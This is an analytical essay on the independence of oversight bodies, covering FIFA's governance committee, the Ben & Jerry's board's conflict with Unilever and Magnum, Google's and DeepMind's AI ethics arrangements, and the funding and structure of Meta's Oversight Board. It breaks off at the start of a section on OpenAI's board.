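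If every term had ended in May 2017 but a body like Pieth's committee had drawn up the candidates, that body could have proposed Borbély and Eckert again or decided that, after several years, it was time for new people. If it had chosen Skouris on its own judgement, he might have done the same job, but nobody could have said that the Council picked him to get rid of Eckert.

Under Brasseur's proposal, the Congress would still have voted, but on short lists of comparably good candidates put forward by outsiders. FIFA's main defence of its process was that it was democratic, and a single outside nominee per seat would have made the vote a formality. A short list would have given the associations a real choice. They might have used it to avoid anyone with Borbély's reputation, but they could not have chosen a candidate the Council had found.

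In this case outside nomination alone would have done more than staggering alone, and Brasseur reached the same view. She thought staggered terms could help but that "the main issue remains who proposes and selects the members". Outside nomination would still have left several gaps:

- The nominator would have to fill vacancies in the middle of a term as well. Otherwise the Council could appoint a successor whenever a member resigned, as it did after Scala.
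- The Congress could still remove members without giving a reason, or lend that power to the Council as it did in 2016. Dismissal would be less tempting if the Council could not choose the replacement.
- FIFA could stop using the nominator. Pieth's committee was temporary, and the 2016 statutes gave its role in nominations to the Council.

Early on, Maduro suggested to Infantino a different remedy, non-renewable terms for members, so that they would have nothing to gain from pleasing the Council. This is a good answer to the problem Scala described, provided that members also cannot be dismissed early, but it does not limit who can replace them. If Borbély and Eckert had been serving single terms that ended in May 2017, the Council could have replaced them with the same successors on the same day, with little public attention.

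### Later rules

In January 2018 the Parliamentary Assembly adopted a resolution on Brasseur's report, but the Assembly has no power over FIFA. FIFA later merged the Governance Committee with the Audit and Compliance Committee. The governance regulations (FIFA, 2022) list the merged body among the independent committees, which is a stronger formal position than that of the old Governance Committee, which reported to the FIFA Council. As before, the Congress elects members for four-year terms, up to a maximum of three. The merged committee has one chair instead of two, so failing to renew one person's term now changes the leadership of both governance and audit.

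## The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2026

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns, chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could force out a colleague. The company's owner therefore could not remove critics by leaving their names off a list of candidates, as the FIFA Council did. Unilever, the British consumer-goods group, agreed to these terms when it bought the company in 2000, and they lasted 25 years. In December 2025 a new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed the rules on who could serve. Within three weeks all six independent directors had lost or left their seats.

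### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. Its share price halved between 1993 and 1999, and buyers appeared. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, against $38 from a group that included Cohen. Van den Hoek explains in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025) that the board also wanted any buyer to recognise the company's social mission and accept an independent board to oversee it. Unilever agreed to both.

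Unilever became the only shareholder through its American subsidiary Conopco. The merger agreement and accompanying documents divided control, and Fried and Reiter set out the division clause by clause.

| Subject | Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Seats (11) | Class I directors fill nine | Fills two, one of them with the chief executive |
| Removal | A majority of the Class I directors can request a colleague's removal | Must carry out the request, and cannot otherwise remove anyone |
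| Social mission | Has "primary responsibility" | Must not prevent the board from doing its job |
| Brand | Can stop the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | Decides the rest |
| Chief executive | One or two members give advice | Appoints, pays and removes |
| Money and operations | Divides up the charitable donations | Has "primary responsibility" |

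Unilever held every power the documents did not expressly give the board. Ben & Jerry's became a close corporation, a form in which Vermont law lets shareholders restrict the board's powers as they see fit. Unilever also chose the chief executive, who hired and directed everyone else, so it controlled most of the company's daily operations.

The board's powers were broad but vague. An attached list of 11 social priorities included sustainability, charity and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows. The mission could evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history. The board had a firmer power over the brand, a veto, but could use it only if a majority of directors reasonably judged that the chief executive's plan was inconsistent with the essential integrity of the brand.

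Class I directors served one-year terms. As at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, short terms gave no chance to replace anyone, because Conopco had to elect whomever the Class I directors designated. Conopco also "shall not otherwise remove any member of the Company Board", according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, filed with the former directors. The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on how long the arrangement would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

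The agreement had two gaps that became important later. According to van den Hoek, it had no procedure for changing the governance structure as circumstances changed. It also entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, a court order to stop a breach, without making clear who could seek one for the company. The company's only shareholder and its chief executive would both be on the other side of any such dispute.

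### Waterbury and the quiet years

In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the company's plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent board objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. The former directors also credit the board with resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients.

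These accounts come from complaints the board wrote once it was suing Unilever, so they reveal little about Unilever's reasons. The board's victory at Waterbury is still surprising, because its formal right to stop the factory closure was weak. Closing a factory looks like an operational decision, and Unilever controlled operations. Unilever probably also had a commercial reason to give way, since it had paid for a brand that customers associated with caring about Vermont.

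For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. Van den Hoek, writing before the December 2025 changes, concluded that the board's composition had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than Unilever's other contractual promises had.

### The West Bank decision

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. From about 2014, activists pressed the company to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the Oakland Institute, a California nonprofit, became chair of the independent board in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger's licence was then amended to cover only the State of Israel, but he kept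 selling in the settlements. Israeli law apparently gave him little choice, because it forbids sellers from discriminating by location.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had the power to decide what the brand should stand for, but the chief executive controlled the company's website, and the people who published the announcement worked for Unilever. Against the board's wishes, the announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board complained to NBC News that this was not its position.

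In response to the announcement, at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, but the company also published disappointing results at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall the announcement caused.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit brought by Zinger, a licensee who was about to lose his licence. It transferred to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the West Bank, including the Hebrew version of the trademarks. As their owner, he could sell the ice cream indefinitely. Fried and Reiter treat this as their main example of guardians defeating their own mission.

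The independent board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever replied that the deal had already closed. The directors argued that the transfer took away control of a brand they were supposed to safeguard. The board's veto covered actions by the chief executive, but the parent company had made this deal itself. A separate clause gave the directors an argument, because it forbade Unilever to prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations. The two sides settled in December 2022, before a trial could test that argument.

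Fried and Reiter think the directors had exceeded their powers. They argue that the historical mission concerned farming, ingredients and charity, that the articles of incorporation call it "nonpartisan", and that the company had sold ice cream in Israel for decades. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) But the mission statement in the same articles also includes eliminating injustices in "international communities" and supporting "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". A director could reasonably read those words to cover the West Bank, though an owner could reasonably read "nonpartisan" to exclude it. The agreement included no way to settle this disagreement short of a lawsuit.

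### Statements, staff and money

In the 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibility for the mission. It also agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to human-rights organisations that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. A 2023 amendment added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Palestinian almond farmers.

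The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever rejected the organisations Mittal chose in 2023, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. Unilever also refused two others she then proposed. In November 2024 the directors sued, alleging that Unilever had missed payments, blocked four statements about Gaza, the first of which called for a ceasefire, and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally. They later alleged that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, had stopped a post for the presidential inauguration in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever called the allegations meritless in a statement to Fortune (2025) and said it remained committed to the social mission.

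As with the 2021 announcement, the board had authority over what Ben & Jerry's stood for but could not publish anything without the cooperation of staff who answered to the chief executive.

That chief executive was David Stever, who had started at the company as a tour guide more than thirty years earlier. The former directors allege that ter Kulve told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if the directors did not change. They also say Unilever criticised him in an annual review for giving in to the board too often. On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace him.

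The merger agreement required Unilever to consult a committee of the board in good faith before removing the chief executive. According to the complaint quoted in DairyReporter's *Unilever ‘attempting to remove’ Ben & Jerry’s CEO* (2025), Unilever had been considering the change for more than four months but gave the directors four days to set up the committee, consider the case and respond in writing. Unilever says that the chief executive, Stever, resigned voluntarily.

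Whichever account is right, Unilever would still have had the final decision after a proper consultation. The independent directors' seats were protected, but Stever, who had to carry out their wishes, depended on the owner for his job, as Harold Evans had at The Times. Stever's successor would know what had happened to him.

Unilever's control over money was just as useful to it. Under the merger agreement it had to fund donations of $1.1 million a year for at least ten years. It paid the Ben & Jerry's Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years, and about $5 million a year by 2025. The two sides disagree about whether Unilever still had to make those payments. In April 2025 Unilever demanded an audit of the foundation, the first in 24 years, and in June it stopped the funding, saying the trustees were resisting basic oversight. The former directors call the audit a pretext, since it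 followed an expansion of their lawsuit. The timing supports them, but a company that has given away $68 million is also entitled to ask where it went. The foundation later joined the lawsuit as a plaintiff, as McQuiston (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

### New rules on who could serve

In 2024 Unilever decided to spin off its ice-cream brands into a separate company. The directors could not stop this, because the 2000 agreement left ownership to Unilever. They complained that Unilever would not discuss how the spin-off would affect their rights. The new company, Magnum, became independent on 6 December 2025 with ter Kulve as chief executive, and Unilever kept a stake of just under 20%. The agreement still applied, since it bound Conopco's successors. Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "will not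 change as a result of the Demerger".

Between 12 and 15 December Magnum introduced new governance documents for Ben & Jerry's, with two rules that mattered most:

- Nobody could serve as an independent director for more than nine years, and years already served counted. This disqualified Mittal, who had served for about 17 years, as well as Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. Mittal lost her seat immediately and the other two had to go by the end of the month.
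- Every director had to certify compliance with Magnum's code of conduct. The remaining three independent directors declined. The former directors say the code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. Fried and Reiter point out that directors already had to follow Unilever's code.

Neither rule alone would have emptied the board. Three of the six independent directors had served less than nine years, so the term limit could not remove them, and Mittal might have signed the code. Three of the nine Class I seats were already vacant. If the directors had kept all nine filled with people appointed in the past few years, they would still have had a majority of the board under the term limit.

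The directors tried to fill one seat with Chris Miller, who had worked for Ben & Jerry's for 17 years and run its social-mission work. The former directors say that ter Kulve welcomed the appointment as "excellent news" and that Magnum rejected it days later under the new bylaws. Magnum says it only asked them to follow the nomination process, which included confirming that Miller met the criteria and would accept the code, according to iTiger's *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director*.

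Magnum also had a separate ground for excluding Mittal, whom it accused of "serious misconduct that rendered her ineligible to serve on the board", according to HNGN's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations*. It relied on Ernst & Young's audit of the foundation and said the foundation had made grants to organisations in which its trustees, including Mittal, held senior posts. The former directors say the audit found no wrongdoing and the company has refused to show them the report. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell which account is accurate.

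The concern is reasonable. Mittal chaired the board that approved money for the foundation, was a trustee of the foundation, and ran a nonprofit that received some of the money. Hershey's trustees had shown what can go wrong when a self-selecting body polices its own conflicts of interest. Under the 2000 agreement, Magnum could have asked a majority of the Class I directors to request her removal, but they were her colleagues, and she had voted to appoint some of them. It could also have sued her for breach of her duties as a director and let a judge decide. It made that claim in court nearly nine months after she had lost her seat.

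The board had shrunk from eight members to two by 20 January 2026, when Magnum told the court that only the chief executive and another appointee of the parent company remained.

### Does disqualifying a director remove her?

Magnum says the former directors lost their seats because they no longer met the conditions for serving, and that it did not remove them. It never claimed that a majority of the Class I directors had asked it to remove anyone. The former directors argue that writing a rule to end their service amounts to removing them.

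Magnum's legal arguments are known mainly from the former directors' reply to them. Magnum argues that the bylaws could lawfully be changed, that it followed the correct procedure, and that the new rules merely "codified" existing requirements. It also argues that the directors had waived their right to object, apparently by accepting bylaw changes in 2022. The defendants say they acted in line with the merger agreement and related governance documents, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

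Part of this argument is persuasive. Term limits are common on protected councils, and the Reuters trustees also have a nine-year limit. The merger agreement also forbids the election of an "Ineligible Director", and it would not need separate provisions for eligibility and removal if they were the same thing.

The former directors rely first on the text of the agreement, which says that the owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director, makes no exception for new eligibility rules, and sets no maximum period of service. They cite a New York case from 1879, *Kent v. Quicksilver Mining Co.*, for the principle that a company cannot change its bylaws to take away a right it has granted by contract. They also note that the defendants' own brief calls the requirements "new", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they codified old ones, and that nobody could have waived an objection in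 2022 to rules written in 2025.

The former directors also argue that the term limits were meant to remove them. Unilever never mentioned a term limit in 25 years, and the new rules came days after the spin-off, during a lawsuit and after alleged threats to get rid of the directors. In *Airgas*, the Delaware Supreme Court treated a bylaw that shortened directors' terms as a removal, despite its form. That reasoning helps the former directors, but a federal court in New York interpreting a contract about a Vermont company does not have to follow it.

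A sensible test of whether a new eligibility condition counts as removal would ask whether it applies to directors already in office and whether it serves any useful purpose besides removing them. If new conditions never counted, an owner could require every director to live in Amsterdam, and the protection against removal would be worthless. If they always counted, an owner could not exclude a director convicted of fraud unless her colleagues agreed.

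On that test, the term limit looks worst for Magnum. Magnum could have ensured turnover by starting the nine years in December 2025 or by applying the limit only to future appointees. The only additional effect of counting past service was to remove the directors then serving. The code is harder to judge. Directors had followed a similar code before, and companies routinely ask for such signatures, so the answer may depend on whether the demands about phones were as intrusive as the former directors say. The three who refused to sign have a further problem, because Magnum can say they left by choice.

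Magnum's case depends largely on how the merger agreement defines "Ineligible Director." If the definition is a fixed list that the parties agreed in 2000, Magnum cannot lengthen it by changing a bylaw. If it refers to company rules in force at the time, Magnum's case is much stronger. The one-year terms would then leave the directors vulnerable, since Magnum could adopt a new rule and anyone it disqualified could not stand at the next annual election.

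People drafting rules for later councils can avoid most of this argument by stating that any rule ending a sitting member's service counts as a removal, and by requiring the council's consent before a new condition applies to current members.

### The August 2026 ruling

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. His main reason was that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He wrote that the board's powers are "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026), and found that they do not include suing for the company. He acknowledged that this conclusion was in tension with the clauses that gave the board its authority.

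The dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, including the complaints of censorship. As reported, the ruling means that these plaintiffs could not enforce Unilever's promises on these matters. It does not find that Unilever kept them. Ben & Jerry's itself might be able to enforce the promises, but Magnum owns the company and chooses its chief executive, so a council in this position depends on its opponent to take its rights to court.

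This defect is worse than the missing rule about term limits because it affects every power the board had. Dow Jones's 2007 agreement with News Corp avoided it by letting the Wall Street Journal's special committee go to court itself and hire lawyers at the owner's expense.

The judge allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules and to sue in their own names over missed payments under the 2022 settlement, including the second $2.5 million instalment and money for the almond farmers. Magnum and Unilever accepted that the payments claim could go ahead for now, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Magnum, which replaced Unilever as the main defendant, welcomed the decision and said the brand was thriving.

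### Three new directors

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte, whose backgrounds include civil rights, free speech and economic equity (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation.

Cohen said the new directors had joined the board improperly (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026). A company spokesperson answered that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement. Under that agreement, however, a majority of the Class I directors in office designates the candidates, and in Magnum's view there were none in office after January. The procedure did not make clear who should restart the board once it was empty. An outside nominator with the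 power to fill vacancies would have prevented Magnum from benefiting from the gap it had created.

The three new directors may turn out to be independent. Their backgrounds suit the mission, they outnumber the parent's two appointees, and if the old rules still apply, they can choose their colleagues and successors. But the company chose them, the first members of a self-perpetuating body, after disqualifying their predecessors. They also know that protection against removal did not keep their predecessors on the board.

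On 4 September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of breaching her duties to the company, being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", preferring friends to independent candidates for the board, and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyer said Magnum was trying to intimidate her and repeating allegations that Unilever executives had once denounced as slander, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal had already sued for defamation in California in March, and Unilever and Magnum have asked the court to dismiss that case.

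As of September 2026 no court had decided whether the eligibility rules broke the merger agreement, whether Mittal had done anything wrong, or whether the three new directors held their seats validly. Even if the former directors won, the remedy would be difficult to decide. Their one-year terms would have ended by the time of a final judgment, so they would have to persuade the judge that they would have re-elected one another. The judge would then have to decide whether they or the three people sitting on the board had the right to fill the nine seats.

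## Councils set up by the company they oversee: Google, DeepMind and Meta

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a contract because the company had more than one bidder and bargained for it. A company that sets up a council to oversee itself has nobody to bargain with, so it decides how much protection to give the council. Google gave none to the AI ethics council it announced in 2019, and closed it after nine days. The founders of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought, spent years asking for real independence and did not get it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went much further with its Oversight Board and promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts.

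### Google's nine-day council

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members were to advise on questions such as facial recognition and bias in algorithms. One member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within a week. Another was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter against her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that the inclusion of a drone company executive also revived worries about military uses of AI. Google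 ended the council on 4 April, saying it could not "function as we wanted".

This failure differed from those at FIFA and Ben & Jerry's. The council had not yet met or blocked a product, and the pressure came from Google's staff, not from executives protecting revenue. But the lack of rules made things worse. Google had picked all eight members, so objections to James became objections to Google, and it had no procedure for deciding whether to remove a member. If an outside nominator had chosen the members, and they could be removed only for misconduct, Google could have told its staff that it could not remove her over their objections. That might not have satisfied them, but the other members could have started work while the argument went on.

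### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought London-based DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed. Google never publicly named the members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had any power.

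In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, which held its more experimental businesses as separate companies. DeepMind's founders wanted DeepMind to become one of these, with its own oversight board. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, discussed the plan with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 9 January 2017 and came away thinking that only details remained. The next day David Drummond, Alphabet's chief lawyer, told Hassabis that Pichai opposed the plan. Pichai thought AI was too valuable to Google to let DeepMind go.

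Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also tried to make DeepMind independent again. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby. The founders also suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, according to The Verge's (2021) summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

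Google's point about the money was reasonable, but because it owned the shares, it did not need to win the argument. The sellers of Ben & Jerry's and Dow Jones settled the terms of their councils before the sale, while they could still refuse to sell. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board before their sale but left its independence to be settled later, when they had little to withhold except their own work. Hoffman's billion dollars could not force Google to sell. Even a legally separate DeepMind would have needed money for researchers and computers, and independent directors who had to ask Google for it would have found it hard to refuse Google much.

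DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Alphabet. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that losing its own chief executive meant the unit lost some independence. Google described the change as an expanded role for Hassabis.

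### Who chose Meta's Oversight Board

When Facebook or Instagram removes a post, or leaves up one that somebody has reported, the person who posted or reported it can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board. A panel of five members decides whether Meta applied its rules and values correctly, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression.

Meta, then called Facebook, put a trust and a separate company between itself and the members of its Oversight Board. Meta gives money to the trust, which was set up under Delaware law in October 2019. The trust owns the separate company, which employs the staff and signs the members' contracts. The trust has one corporate trustee, a bank's trust company, and several individual trustees, who also manage the company the trust owns.

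Under the charter, which Oversight Board (2023) reproduces, Meta selected the first co-chairs and then chose the other members jointly with them. The trustees formally appointed everyone. Meta named the first 20 members in May 2020, according to Lawfare.

The board now recruits its own members. A committee of members proposes candidates, the full board votes, and the individual trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject them. Meta kept some influence for a while after the launch. When Paolo Carozza, Khaled Mansour and Pamela San Martin joined, Adgully's *Meta appoints new members in its Oversight Board* quoted a Meta vice president as saying that Meta had "worked together with the board" to select them. The bylaws of June 2025 leave this work to the committee, although anyone, including Meta, can still suggest names.

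### How safe the members are

Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The charter provides for appointments to be staggered over three years, but the first 20 members arrived together, so their first terms ended together. The bylaws stagger only the co-chairs' second terms, so that they don't all leave at once. Facebook had planned a board of 40. If it had added the other 20 over the next two years, no more than half the seats would have come up for renewal at the same time.

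The lack of staggering matters less here than it did at FIFA, because renewal is close to automatic. According to Oversight Board (2025), the trustees approve any member who wants to stay and has fulfilled the contract. This largely prevents removal by non-renewal, which is how the FIFA Council got rid of Borbély and Eckert. The trust agreement also requires the company's managers to get the individual trustees' consent before dropping a member at the end of a term, but the managers and trustees are the same people.

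The trustees can dismiss a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content. They judge whether a breach has occurred. The code is fairly broad. It disqualifies a member over any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", and it requires members to honour any extra agreements with Meta, such as confidentiality agreements, that the trust's company asks them to sign. Unlike Magnum, which rewrote the rules at Ben & Jerry's, Meta cannot change the code by itself because changes need the trustees' approval.

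Members are disqualified if they take part in a lawsuit against Meta. This is a sensible rule for people who judge Meta's decisions, but it means that members who think Meta has broken its promises to the board risk their seats if they sue. The trust or its company might be able to sue instead, if the trustees were willing.

### Meta's hold over the trustees

Meta appoints the individual trustees and picks their chair. The trust pays each of them $200,000 a year, and the chair $220,000, before adjustment for inflation.

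The trustees are much easier to replace than the board members. The trust agreement attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) lets Meta direct a trustee to resign, "with or without cause", during a six-month window that opens after two years of service. If Meta does nothing, the trustee starts a three-year term, and Meta has the same power again around the end of it. Trustees can serve any number of terms, so one who wants to stay always faces another decision by Meta.

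Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if somebody has formally accused that person of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain crimes in a complaint to a law enforcement authority. The accusation does not have to be proven.

The trust agreement allows up to eleven individual trustees. Six were serving in August 2023, so Meta could have appointed five more at once, leaving its new appointees one short of a majority. The 2025 bylaws set a maximum of six trustees, but the trust agreement prevails if the two conflict.

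If Meta wanted compliant board members, it would therefore have to replace most of the trustees, which could take up to about three years, and then rely on the new ones to find breaches of the code. The new trustees would have legal duties to the trust and might refuse to cooperate, as Air Products' nominees on the Airgas board did. This would be a slow and conspicuous way to punish a ruling, and Meta has easier options.

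### What the board can decide

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. These rulings are binding under the charter, but in the trust agreement Meta says only that it "intends" to follow them. If the board also recommends a policy change, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but can reject the recommendation.

Meta's Oversight Board can review only what its rules allow, and they exclude private messages, WhatsApp, marketplace listings and decisions about intellectual property unless Meta decides otherwise. Meta may let the board review new features but does not have to. It can also refuse a request for information if it thinks the board does not reasonably need it, or if it sees legal, privacy or safety problems.

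As the table shows, Meta cannot openly shrink this jurisdiction without the board's agreement. In the table, "trustees" means the individual trustees, including when they act as managers of the company.

| Document | What it covers | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | Trustees and money | Trustees, corporate trustee and Meta |
| Charter | The board's basic powers | Most trustees, most board members and Meta |
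| Bylaws on membership | Recruitment, terms and committees | Two-thirds of the board, and the trustees |
| Bylaws on Meta's duties | Scope, funding and responses to rulings | Meta and the trustees, plus two-thirds of the board if it would lose a power |
| Code of conduct | Grounds for removal | Trustees, plus Meta on conflicts of interest, contact with governments and disqualifications |

These are good protections, and the Ben & Jerry's agreement lacked a clause like the one requiring a two-thirds vote. But the same table shows that the board cannot widen its own powers without Meta. No clause stops Meta from changing the content policies that the board applies.

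### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and aim its automated filters mainly at the most serious violations. The Oversight Board's charter lets Meta ask the board for an advisory opinion on a policy question, but Meta did not have to ask for one before making these changes and did not do so.

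The board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. But in rulings published that April, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, and recommended that Meta carry one out.

No member lost a seat and the board lost no formal power, but its work changed because it mainly reviews whether Meta has followed its own policies. Once Meta removes a rule, a user who wants a post taken down can no longer rely on it, and the board can argue only from Meta's stated values and human rights norms. Similarly, if a council at an AI company checked whether each model met the company's safety policy, management could weaken the policy without changing the council.

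Meta's defenders can reply that writing the rules is the company's job, and that nobody elected the Oversight Board to set speech policy for billions of people. That is a fair argument against giving the board a veto over policy, but a weaker one against asking its opinion first, since Meta could have ignored the answer.

### Rulings and recommendations

The best evidence in the board's favour is that Meta has carried out its rulings on individual posts, including embarrassing ones. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but declined the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

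Meta's obedience to its Oversight Board's binding rulings is a real achievement, since Google's council never gave any advice and most company advisory boards cannot overturn anything. But Meta gives up little by obeying, because each ruling affects only one post and any identical ones that Meta decides it can feasibly find. The charter does not allow the board to make a binding ruling that would threaten a large part of Meta's revenue, and the company's obedience so far is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

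Recommendations can be more burdensome for Meta. The board issued more than 300 of them between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75%, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. A purely decorative board would probably achieve a lower share. But the percentage counts a request for a clearer notice to users the same as a request to change how Meta treats politicians. It also doesn't account for changes Meta would have made anyway. Board members who want to be useful have a reason to recommend things that Meta might accept, which would raise the share without showing greater influence.

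### The next budget

Meta funded the board through the trust several years in advance, as Schuett and colleagues advise. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced an initial $130 million in December 2019, and Meta announced another $150 million in July 2022. The Oversight Board said that these contributions were irrevocable and that the trust could spend them only on its stated purpose. Meta therefore cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes.

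Meta can, however, decline to give more, because the trust agreement, with narrow exceptions, doesn't require anyone to add to the fund. The bylaws committed Meta to paying upfront for at least six years and let it decide later amounts after reading the trust's annual reports on the board's effectiveness. Meta therefore evaluates the board that reviews its decisions, and has to be satisfied before it pays again. Unilever showed how quickly a parent company can use this kind of control when it halted payments to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025.

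In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff expected layoffs. According to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026), Meta was trying to cut costs to pay for AI infrastructure and had spent the previous year dismantling much of its moderation system. The cuts may have had nothing to do with the board's criticism. A council without guaranteed future funding is as exposed to ordinary cost-cutting as to retaliation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

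The following month Carozza, by then a co-chair, announced new money that would secure the board's operations through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* he said Meta would keep referring difficult cases and responding to the board's recommendations. The new contribution was $13 million, less than a tenth of the 2022 contribution. Quartz (2026) reported that only part of the money for 2028 had arrived, while talks about the board's future continued.

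An endowment would have avoided this. If the first $130 million was to last six years, the board would cost about $22 million a year. A fund that earned 4% a year after inflation would need about $540 million to pay that indefinitely, almost twice what Meta gave in 2019 and 2022 together. Meta could afford it, but the trust is not set up for this. Without Meta's consent, it may keep its money only in a fund of short-term US government debt, which earns little after inflation. A body with a permanent endowment is also harder to correct, as the Hershey trustees showed, because it never has to ask anyone for money.

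A cheaper alternative would be a rolling commitment, in which Meta paid each year for the board's costs six years later. Meta could still stop paying, but the board would always have several years of funding left and no reason to soften a ruling as a renewal date approached.

The board could also find other customers. It has tried to interest AI companies in its services, and one option discussed in April was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The trustees had already widened the trust's purpose in 2023 to cover content decisions on "one or more online platforms". But changing the charter or setting up a new company under the trust still requires Meta's agreement. Quartz reported that Meta had not moved forward with the board's plan to work with AI companies.

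The timing of the next decision is also likely to make recruitment harder. Any of the first 20 members still on the board in May 2029 will have served nine years and will have to leave. The board would have to replace them around the time the money runs out, and few good candidates are likely to accept a three-year term that the board has no budget for.

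## The OpenAI nonprofit board before and after November 2023

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the protected council at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, existed before the company it oversaw. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary to raise money from investors. Those investors could not appoint or remove the nonprofit's directors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Five days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

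### A board that investors could not remove

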